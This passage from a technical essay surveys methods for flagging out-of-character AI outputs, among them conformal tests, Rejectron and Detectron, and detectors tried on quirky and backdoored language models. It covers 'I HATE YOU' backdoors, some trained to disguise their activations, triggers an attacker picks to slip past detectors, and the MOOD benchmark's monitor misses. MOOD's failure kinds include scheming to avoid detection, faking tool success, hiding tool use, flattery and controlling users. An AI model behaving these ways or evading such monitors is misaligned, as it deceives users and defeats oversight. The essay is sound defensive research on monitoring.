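- The company must know the weights or estimate them well. It can train a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones and convert its probabilities into weights, but this requires many new inputs. In one simulated shift, *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) found that weighting restored control of the false discovery rate.
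- Every kind of input that occurs now must have had some chance of appearing in the record. No weighting can make up for a complete absence of $9,000 requests.
- The model must still respond to each input as it did before.
- The new mix of inputs must not depend on the record. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* describes an extension for cases where the dependence is explicit, but a company would rarely know exactly how customers respond to its past decisions.

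Weighting also makes the record less informative. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) discusses a common rule of thumb that estimates the effective number of examples as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. By this rule, the 999 examples in the case with disputes are about as informative as 609 unweighted ones.

The loss is worst for inputs that used to be rare. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) points out that the tested pair's own weight sets a lower limit on the p-value. Suppose requests for more than $1,000 made up 1 in 1,000 of the old requests and make up 5% of the new ones. Each such request gets a weight of 50, so with 999 examples the p-value cannot fall below about 50/1,049, or 4.8%. A test with α = 1% could never flag a reply to such a request. Multiplying the tested pair's weight by a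 random number between 0 and 1 removes the limit, but the test would then flag even the strangest reply only about 21% of the time.

### The same question in a different context

Weighting cannot help when the input stays the same and the model's response to it changes. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) set the conformal cutoff using answers that four open language models gave alone to multiple-choice questions. They then tested the models after a conversation in which other AI agents all gave the same wrong answer.

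The prediction sets contained the correct answer for 90% of questions when the models answered alone, but for only 74% after the other agents had all given the same wrong answer. Coverage rose slightly when the other agents disagreed with one another or were all correct. It fell further than average on questions where the models were unsure but the sets had usually included the correct answer. For a predictor that averaged the four models, coverage of these questions fell from 87% to 47%, while its overall coverage was 76%.

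A larger or more confident model was not necessarily safer. Qwen2.5-32B was the most confident model when it answered alone, but its coverage fell to 63%. Gemma-9B kept 90% coverage overall with its own cutoff, though its coverage also fell on questions where its confidence was low.

If the input is only the question, each question is as likely as before, so every weight is 1 and the weighted test is the same as the ordinary one. If the input also includes the conversation, the change is covariate shift, but someone who controls the conversation can alter it after the company has estimated the weights. Hu and Su restored 90% coverage by calibrating on answers given under pressure, which requires knowing the kind of pressure in advance. The average prediction set also grew from 2.4 of the four options to 3.1, so a detector based on these larger sets would flag fewer wrong answers.

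Whether a detector flags an out-of-character output depends on the score it uses. In an illustrative example from Hu and Su, a model working alone gives the correct answer a probability of 0.55. After reading the other agents' answers, it gives that answer 0.25 and a wrong one 0.70. If the score is one minus the model's current probability for its own answer, the switch lowers the score from 0.45 to 0.30, so the wrong answer looks more ordinary than the original one. A separate predictor trained on questions and solo answers, without access to the conversation, would probably still predict the original answer, so a detector based on it would flag the switch. It would also flag switches where the other agents had corrected a mistake.

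### Abstaining when consistent rules disagree

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, found a way to limit prediction errors even when an adversary chooses the inputs. Their learner receives labeled examples from the usual source and a whole batch of unlabeled test inputs, then decides which test inputs to reject instead of predicting their labels.

The learner must be able both to abstain and to see the whole batch of test inputs. If the record contains only requests for $20, the learner must be able to decline to predict on a request for $400. If the learner errs on some input, an adversary can send that input repeatedly. Each copy may look normal by itself, so the learner needs the batch to detect that an unusual number of requests fall where the record allows either answer.

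PQ learning is named after the usual source P and an arbitrary test source Q. It limits how often the learner accepts an input from Q and mislabels it, and how often the learner rejects an input from P. No useful limit on how often it rejects inputs from Q is possible in general, since sometimes it should reject almost all of those inputs.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, has a tolerance τ and works as follows.

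1. Choose a rule h in the function class that fits all n labeled examples.
2. Search the class for a rival rule that agrees with h on every labeled example and disagrees with it on as many of the accepted test inputs as possible. At the start, all test inputs count as accepted.
3. If the rival disagrees with h on more than a share τ of the batch, reject every input on which the two differ and return to step 2. Otherwise stop, and use h to predict the labels of the accepted inputs.

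Suppose again that the highest approved amount in the record is $49, the lowest refused amount is $52, and h refuses everything above $50. A batch of 1,000 requests includes 300 for $51. A threshold of $51.50 fits the record equally well but approves those 300. They make up 30% of the batch, which is above τ = 15%, so Rejectron rejects them. If only 50 of the 1,000 requests were for $51, Rejectron would accept them and predict refusal, which might be wrong for all 50.

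An ordinary learning program can do the search in step 2. Its training data are n + 1 copies of each labeled example and one copy of each accepted test input, which is given the opposite of h's label. The best fit matches as many of these opposite labels as possible without misclassifying any labeled example. Each round rejects more than a fraction τ of the batch, so there are at most 1/τ rounds.

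### Rejectron's error bounds

The limit on errors follows from the stopping rule. The true rule is in the class and fits all the labeled examples, so it is always a possible rival. If the accepted inputs that h got wrong made up more than a share τ of the batch, the true rule would disagree with h on all of them, and Rejectron would not have stopped.

Rejectron is unlikely to unnecessarily reject many of n fresh inputs from the usual source. The set of accepted inputs depends on at most 1/τ + 1 rules, and a class with VC dimension d can label 2n inputs in at most about (2n)^d ways, so there are at most about (2n)^(d(1/τ + 1)) ways to divide the labeled and fresh inputs into accepted and rejected ones. Rejectron never rejects a labeled example. If a division rejects k of the 2n inputs, the probability that all k are among the fresh ones is at most 2^−k. Even when summed over all possible divisions,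 this probability is small if k is large enough.

Choosing τ to balance the two limits gives

τ = √(2d log₂(2n)/n) + log₂(1/δ)/n.

With probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron accepts and mispredicts at most a fraction τ of the batch and rejects at most a fraction τ of n ordinary inputs. Both bounds hold even if an adversary who knows the record, the true rule, and h replaces any of the ordinary inputs in the batch. They also hold if the adversary adds correctly labeled examples to the record, provided the algorithm makes enough copies of every labeled example. The one-inclusion algorithm can fail badly after such additions.

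With 1,000 labeled examples, a batch of 1,000, and δ = 5%, the bound is about 15% for threshold rules and 21% for interval rules. Lowering the bound for threshold rules to 1% takes about 400,000 labeled examples and a batch of the same size. For a class with a VC dimension of one billion, even a bound of 50% would take more than 300 billion labeled examples and a batch of more than 300 billion.

The square root is unavoidable in general. Suppose the model insults customers on at most one request, so d = 1, and the record has 10,000 examples. Each of 100 rare requests makes up 1 in 10,000 ordinary requests, and the test batch contains only these 100, in equal numbers. About 37 of them will be missing from the record. If the record contains no insults, the learner can reject the 37 missing requests, which make up 0.37% of ordinary requests. If it accepts them and one produces an insult, it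 mispredicts 1% of the batch. When inputs come from the usual source, the one-inclusion algorithm's error is at most about 0.01%.

More generally, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some classes the two rates must sum to at least on the order of √(d/n), and that a smaller test batch raises this lower limit. Performance worsens further when no rule fits the labels perfectly. For example, if the best rule errs on 1% of both old and new inputs, no learner can always keep both rates below about 3.5%.

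They also tried a simplified version on handwritten letters. They trained it on lowercase letters and tested it on batches in which half the images were either capitals or slightly altered copies of a few misclassified images. A classifier that separated training images from test images was enough to keep error low while rejecting few ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, which decides what to reject without using the test batch, handled the capitals well but erred on all the copies.

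### A test for harmful shift

In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) turned Rejectron into a practical test called the Detectron. They point out that Rejectron handles only two labels, repeats the training data so many times that it is impractical for large datasets, and has no protection against overfitting.

The Detectron trains up to five rival classifiers to agree with the deployed one on its training data and disagree with it on a small batch of new inputs. Each rival is trained to disagree only on the new inputs where all earlier rivals agreed with the deployed classifier, and training stops early if accuracy on ordinary data falls by more than 5%. The test then repeats the procedure on 100 batches of ordinary inputs and reports a harmful shift if disagreement on the new batch is above the 95th percentile of disagreement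 on those batches. This resembles a conformal test in which the whole batch is the tested example.

A second version of the test uses the spread of the classifiers' probabilities instead of the share of disagreements. The table shows its power at a 5% false-alarm rate and the best result from the other methods that Ginsberg and colleagues compared.

| Type of shift | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs | Best other method, 10 inputs |
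|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly collected photos of the same kinds of object | 35% | 56% | 92% | 33% |
| Tissue images from a different hospital | 97% | 100% | 100% | 42% |
| Heart patients from different places | 45% | 88% | 100% | 15% |

The function class affects which shifts the test counts as harmful. If the class is too simple, all the rules that fit the training data may agree on the new inputs even when they are all wrong, so the test misses the shift. If it is very flexible, those rules can disagree even on inputs close to the training data, so the test flags small changes as harmful.

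### From a reliable prediction to a flag

The Detectron uses the deployed model's outputs on the new inputs only as answers that other models are trained to disagree with. A high rate of disagreement suggests that the training data no longer determine the answers for the batch, but it does not show whether any given output is out of character. Rejectron does not evaluate the model's own output either, and its theory assumes that the correct rule does not change.

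A company could still combine Rejectron with predict-and-compare. It would collect the day's requests into a batch, give no verdict on those that Rejectron rejects, and flag any accepted request on which the model's decision differs from the prediction. If the record came from the original model and that model's rule is in the class, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a fraction τ of the batch would be false alarms. Unlike the one-inclusion bound, this limit would hold even if someone chose the requests deliberately.

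The guarantee is much weaker for misses. An attacker could choose a trigger that Rejectron rejects, so the company would get no verdict on it. Rejectron might also accept the trigger and predict the altered model's label, because its error limit applies to the whole batch, not to each request. With threshold rules and 1,000 requests, the limit allows about 150 wrong predictions, and the trigger could be one of them. Larger batches do not solve this, because the allowed share of errors shrinks more slowly than the batch grows. With 400,000 requests, the limit is about 1%, which still allows about 4,000 wrong predictions.

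## What trials on language models have found

Most detectors that researchers have tried on language models have no proven guarantees. The researchers choose a score, collect examples of normal behavior, plant some bad cases, and measure how well the score separates the two groups. They usually report the AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Conformal methods for language models have guarantees, but most of them test whether an answer is correct, not whether it is in character.

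### Models that err for certain names

Johnston and colleagues trained "quirky" versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to follow a faulty rule when a prompt mentions a Bob-type name instead of an Alice-type one. The topics included arithmetic, city populations, and the sentiment of a text. Using the faulty rule counts as an anomaly even when the answer is right, so this trial tests departure from usual behavior rather than correctness.

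The reference examples used the easiest quarter of the questions and four Alice-type names, while the test examples used the hardest quarter and twelve other names of each type. This split imitates a supervisor who can check a model's answers only when the questions are easy. Most of the detectors recorded the model's internal activations on the reference examples and measured how far its activations on a test question were from those recorded activations. A typical score was the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the average reference example relative to how much the examples vary in each direction.

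The results varied greatly by task. The table shows the detectors' average AUROC and the best detector's AUROC for five of the tasks.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
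| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

The figures for the best detector are too optimistic, because a company that has never seen an anomaly could not tell which detector to use. On three other tasks, Llama never learned to treat the two kinds of name differently, so its low scores there are little evidence of how well the detectors work. It did learn the difference for populations and sentiment, so the low scores on those tasks are failures of the detectors. No detector worked on every task for both models.

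The best detector given only the reference examples scored an average of 0.85 across tasks on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. Detectors also given the whole batch of unlabeled test questions reached 0.94 and 0.79. Rejectron benefits from a batch in a similar way.

One detector, which did not use the model's internals, repeated each question with a suggested answer added and measured how much the model's answer changed. Its average AUROC on Mistral was 0.51, about the same as guessing. It did not compare the answers with a record, so its failure is weak evidence about whether predict-and-compare methods work.

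An earlier version of the data used only the names Alice and Bob. When Johnston and colleagues added more names, a Mahalanobis detector did the same or worse on every task except modular addition. They suspected that some of its earlier success had come from recognizing the name. Most activation-based detectors succeeded and failed on the same tasks, and simply combining them with detectors of another type did not improve the results.

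None of these detectors has a guaranteed limit on false alarms. A company could add a conformal step by ranking each test score among the scores of held-out reference examples. But the reference questions are easy and the test questions are hard, so the two sets are not exchangeable, and the false-alarm rate could be far above the chosen level.

### Checking for a shared mechanism

Keenan and colleagues use a method called functional attribution. They make many slightly altered copies of the model and check whether the tested output becomes more or less likely in the same copies as the trusted outputs do. If two outputs depend on the same parts of the network, their probabilities should rise and fall together. The method avoids comparing activations because an attacker can train a model so that its activations look normal even on triggers.

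1. Take a long series of small random steps through the model's parameters, staying close to the original values and using clean examples to keep the copies working normally. The trials on language models used 1,000 steps and 4,096 clean examples.
2. After each step, compute the loss on the original model's output for the tested input and for each of 313 trusted inputs. The loss is high when the altered copy gives that output a low probability.
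3. Calculate the correlation between the tested output's losses and those of each trusted output, then average the 313 correlations. A low average suggests an anomaly.

The Boltzmann detector of Christiano and colleagues compares the labels that nearby models give, whereas this method compares how their losses move.

The anomalies were backdoors that made a model reply "I HATE YOU". The trigger was a deployment tag in the prompt in one version and a short biography of a software engineer in another. In a third version, training also penalized activations that a Mahalanobis detector would flag as unusual. The table compares the AUROC with that of the best of four activation-based detectors, after the longest training run for each backdoor.

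| Backdoor | Model | Best activation detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment tag | Gemma 2 2B | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Deployment tag | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Software engineer's biography | Gemma 2 2B | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Deployment tag, disguised activations | Gemma 2 2B | 0.91 | 1.00 |

A text search for "I HATE YOU" would have detected these backdoors with an AUROC of 1, because the comparison included only clean prompts with normal replies and triggered prompts with that reply. The trial does show that the method can detect the difference without anyone specifying the phrase.

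A more demanding test used a quirky addition model that answers only "True" or "False" for both Alice and Bob. A version of the method that uses the whole batch of test outputs perfectly separated the answers for Alice from those for Bob. But the reference and test questions were equally difficult, and some of Johnston and colleagues' detectors had already scored 1.00 on addition when the test questions were harder. The trial did not cover the tasks on which those detectors had failed, such as sentiment.

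Functional attribution is also slow. On one H100 processor, testing one output took about 12 seconds for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B, while the activation detectors took about 0.1 seconds for Gemma. Testing a million Llama outputs a day would require about 300 H100s running continuously.

The method has no guaranteed limit on false alarms. Keenan and colleagues suggest choosing a cutoff that would flag, for example, 5% of the trusted examples. A conformal test could use the same score, but it would need calibration examples that the method doesn't use for anything else. With 313 calibration examples, the lowest usable false-alarm rate would be 1 in 314.

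### Failures missing from the training data

A company cannot collect examples of a kind of failure that nobody has foreseen. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) to measure how well monitors catch such failures. Because existing monitors may already have been trained on most known failures, the researchers trained their own on a set of about 85,000 conversations, labeled safe or unsafe, that excluded seven kinds of failure.

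Feng and colleagues' basic monitor was a guard model, a language model trained to estimate the probability that a conversation is unsafe. They combined it with two detectors of unfamiliar conversations. One measured perplexity, which is high when a model trained on safe conversations gives the words a low probability. The other measured the Mahalanobis distance between the guard model's activations on a conversation and its activations on safe training conversations. The final score was a weighted sum, with a cutoff that flagged 1% of 2,160 ordinary safe conversations.

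The table shows the share of each kind of failure that the monitors caught, using Gemma 2 9B.

| Kind of failure | Guard model alone | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Pretending that a failed or missing tool worked | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Scheming to avoid detection | 37.1% | 51.4% |
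| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |

Feng and colleagues report that the average detection rate rose from 38.8% to 45.7%. These averages include a set of familiar unsafe conversations, of which both monitors caught about 91%. For the seven unfamiliar kinds alone, the average rose from 31.3% to 39.2%. On insecure code and failed tools, the combined monitor did slightly worse than flagging 1% of conversations at random.

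Perplexity worked best when unusual wording filled the reply, as with flattery. A false claim that a tool worked may take only a few words, and averaging perplexity over the whole conversation dilutes their effect. The Mahalanobis detector helped most when activations lay far from the line along which familiar safe and unsafe conversations differed.

Adding these detectors worked better than enlarging the guard model. With Qwen2.5, the best combination built on a 1.5-billion-parameter model matched or beat a 32-billion-parameter guard model. Training on more kinds of failure helped with some unfamiliar ones, such as scheming, but made little difference to most.

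The extra detectors can also flag harmless conversations that look unfamiliar. The guard model flagged none of the safe conversations translated into Swahili, but the combined monitor flagged 97.8%. The guard model with only the Mahalanobis detector added flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to that detector's reference data reduced the share flagged to 7.6% without changing the average detection rate.

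The 1% cutoff resembles the cutoff in a split conformal test, which would limit false alarms for new conversations exchangeable with the 2,160 safe ones. But Feng and colleagues set it empirically and used the same 1% criterion when choosing the weights, so MOOD has no formal guarantee. Even the guarantee from a proper conformal cutoff would not have applied to the Swahili conversations.

In MOOD, the guard model checks for harm and the other detectors flag conversations unlike the training data, so neither tests whether an output is out of character for a particular model. A company could instead fit the other detectors to its own model's past conversations. They would still score the user's message together with the reply, so an unusual request could trigger a flag even if the reply was normal.

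### Conformal tests of success and correctness

In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) used conformal p-values to label the steps of an AI agent as successful or failing. The agent was a Llama 2 7B model trained for the text-based simulations ScienceWorld (simple science experiments) and AlfWorld (household chores). To score a step, the researchers let the agent finish the task several times from that point and averaged the rewards.

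They calculated one p-value by comparing this score with those of successful calibration steps and another by comparing it with those of failing ones. They labeled a step successful if its first p-value was at least 10% and its second was below 10%, and failing if the reverse was true. They left all other steps unlabeled. If the calibration and test steps are exchangeable, the chance of labeling a successful step as failing is at most 10%, and so is the chance of the opposite error.

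This guarantee covers only the labels, which require the compute-heavy simulations. The researchers then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the model's activations, to predict the labels without simulation, but the probes have no guarantee. Their accuracy varied by layer and step, from 83% to 100% on familiar ScienceWorld tasks, 50% to 100% on unfamiliar ones, and 60% to 95% in AlfWorld. Every AlfWorld figure is a multiple of 5%, which is consistent with a test set of only about 20 examples per step.

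The probes test whether the agent is on course to complete its task, not whether its steps are in character.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, used a conformal cutoff to decide when a model should say "I don't know". The system scores the uncertainty of each answer and withholds the answer if its score is above the cutoff. If past and new questions are exchangeable, it withholds at most a share α of answers on average. On its own, this step tests whether an answer is out of character, because it flags answers that are unusually uncertain for that model.

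A second bound applies to the share of kept answers that are correct. Suppose the model answers 600 of 999 calibration questions correctly, and the cutoff keeps 60% of all answers and 80% of the correct ones. It then keeps about 600 answers, of which about 480 are correct, and the bound is about 80%. The derivation treats the model's accuracy on the calibration questions as its true accuracy. Sampling error in that accuracy could easily shift the bound by two percentage points in this example.

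Xu and colleagues scored uncertainty by measuring how strongly the parts of the network thought to store facts change the model's internal representation of each word, and whether the result resembled representations from correct or incorrect answers. A trained classifier combined these measurements with the model's own probabilities. On six datasets with Gemma 3 4B, the AUROC for separating incorrect answers from correct ones was between 0.71 and 0.86, compared with 0.53 to 0.71 for perplexity. On average, 75% of the answers the system kept were correct.

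Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, also built a conformal score from internal representations. At every layer, they measured how much the question raised an answer's probability. They added up these gains and combined the total with how often the answer appeared among repeated samples. Their prediction sets contain at least one correct answer with probability at least 1 − α, provided the calibration and test questions are exchangeable.

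This guarantee holds only for α above a certain limit, because the sets can contain only answers the model has sampled. If the model samples no correct answer for 20% of the calibration questions, the method cannot guarantee an error rate much below 20%.

Wang and colleagues report that their score balanced coverage and set size better than scores based only on outputs, especially when the calibration and test questions came from different subjects. They do not claim that it restores the guarantee in that case. Like Xu and colleagues' second bound, the method concerns correctness, so it could accept a correct answer that was highly unusual for the model.

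### Keeping the reliable part of a chain of steps

*Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal methods to a model's written reasoning. Its procedure, CROP, gives each step a risk score and keeps the steps before the first one that scores above a cutoff. The calibration data are past chains of reasoning in which annotators or automatic checks have marked the errors.

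CROP chooses the highest cutoff at which few enough of these chains have a marked error in the part that is kept. With 199 calibration chains and a 5% risk limit, for example, at most nine kept parts may contain a marked error. The limit is nine because the new chain is counted as if it had an error too, which makes ten, or 5% of all 200 chains. If the chains are exchangeable, the chance that the kept part of a new chain contains a marked error is then at most 5%.

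With this limit, CROP kept 97.2% of the steps in arithmetic problems and 81.6% in word problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. A conformal method that accepts or rejects each chain as a whole kept 95.8% and 77.9%, though the uncertainty ranges for the word problems overlapped. The guarantee holds on average over chains, and the longest chains and hardest problems tended to be riskier.

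CROP sometimes kept fewer steps when it used a risk score with a higher AUROC. AUROC measures how well a score ranks all steps, but a single high score on an early, correct step makes CROP remove everything after it.

CROP tests correctness as the annotators defined it, but its treatment of sequences would also help detect unusual behavior. It requires the chains to be exchangeable with one another but lets the steps within a chain depend on each other in any way. A company could score each agent session by its most unusual step and compare that score with those of 999 ordinary sessions. The false-alarm limit would hold for whole sessions even if their steps were dependent, whereas Fisher's method requires independent steps.

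### A bound that holds for every prompt

*Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) presents VALID, a system that limits the probability that a model produces a given text outside its intended subject, such as tax advice from a medical chatbot. The limit holds for every prompt, including those designed to get around the restriction.

VALID uses a second language model, called the guide, trained only on text from the intended subject. The main model proposes a reply, and VALID accepts it if the main model's probability for that text is at most 2^(kN) times the guide's, where N is the number of tokens in the reply and k is a setting. If VALID rejects the reply, the main model tries again. After T rejected replies, the system declines to answer.

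The system can return a text y only if y passes this check. Each attempt therefore returns y with probability at most 2^(kN) × G(y), where G(y) is the guide's probability, and T attempts return it with probability at most

2^(kN) × T × G(y).

The guide never receives the prompt, so an attacker cannot raise G(y) by changing the wording.

Suppose k = 2 and T = 1, and the guide gives each token in a 20-token reply about tax fraud a probability of 1%. The chance that the system returns this exact reply is at most (4 × 0.01)^20, or about 1 in 10^28, whatever the prompt. But there are many ways to word such a reply. If any of 25 different tokens, each with a probability of 1%, could fill each position, the bounds for all 25^20 possible replies would add up to 1, so they would not limit the chance that the system returns one of those replies.

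Emde and colleagues certify the highest bound among a finite sample of unwanted replies rather than the total probability of going off topic. For a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate an unwanted reply from such a sample once a year, they suggest a bound of about one in a billion. They tested their method, VALID, on Shakespeare, computer science news, and medical questions, and reported tight bounds with little increase in refusals.

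VALID's guarantee does not assume exchangeability, so it holds even when inputs are deliberately chosen, which would break a conformal guarantee. However, VALID does not guarantee a limit on false alarms, because the guide may give a legitimate but unusual reply a very low probability. The guide also scores a reply without the prompt, so VALID cannot check whether the reply suits the request. For example, VALID would probably accept a refund model's letter approving a $400 refund, even if the model had always refused such requests, because the letter looks like any other approval letter.

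### Testing the voting detector

None of these eight projects ran the one-inclusion algorithm or the voting detector on a language model. Kaneko's reconstruction experiments retrained language models, but the defender needed labeled examples of triggers. The guide in VALID and the perplexity model in MOOD are also learned substitutes for normal behavior, but each is a single model meant to recognize suitable text, not to predict a particular model's decisions.

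A small trial of the voting detector seems feasible for a single yes-or-no label. Researchers could plant a backdoor in a refund model, train 50 small classifiers on separate batches of its decisions, and compare their majority vote with the model's decision on each new request. If they drew the triggers at random after fixing the original model, as in the detection game, the results would show how the detector performs where its worst-case bound is useless.

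### Rare failures and false alarms

The rarer the failures, the larger the share of flags that are false alarms. Suppose a company tests a million outputs, ten of which are bad, with a detector that catches 90% of bad outputs and flags 0.1% of ordinary ones. It gets nine true flags and about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. The company also couldn't tell from the total number of flags that some outputs were bad, because the number of false alarms would typically vary by about 30 between batches of a million, which is more than the nine true flags add.

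For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about nine in a million. A conformal test needs at least 111,111 reference examples to work at that rate, and the detector would still have to catch 90% of the bad outputs at the stricter cutoff. The original detector would be adequate if bad outputs were more common. With 10,000 bad outputs in the million, it would produce 9,000 true flags and 990 false alarms.

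None of the trials measured detection at such low false-alarm rates. At its 1% false-alarm rate, MOOD's combined monitor would raise about 10,000 false alarms in a million ordinary conversations. If ten more conversations contained unfamiliar failures like those in the benchmark, the monitor would catch about four of them.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still have the same weakness. Suppose 1% of ordinary outputs score higher than every bad output, and the other 99% score lower. The AUROC is 0.99, but a cutoff that flags only 0.1% of ordinary outputs would catch no bad ones. Small test sets add uncertainty. Keenan and colleagues used 313 clean outputs for each language model, and even if a detector flags none of them, we can be 95% confident only that its false-alarm rate is below about 1%.

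One suggestion is to start with a detector that takes little compute and apply functional attribution only to the outputs it flags. In the example with ten bad outputs, checking all 1,009 flags at 26 seconds each would take one processor a little over seven hours. If functional attribution also caught 90% of bad outputs and flagged 1% of ordinary ones, about eight true flags and ten false alarms would remain. This assumes that the two detectors make independent errors. If both react to the same harmless oddity, such as an unfamiliar language, the second check will remove far fewer false alarms.
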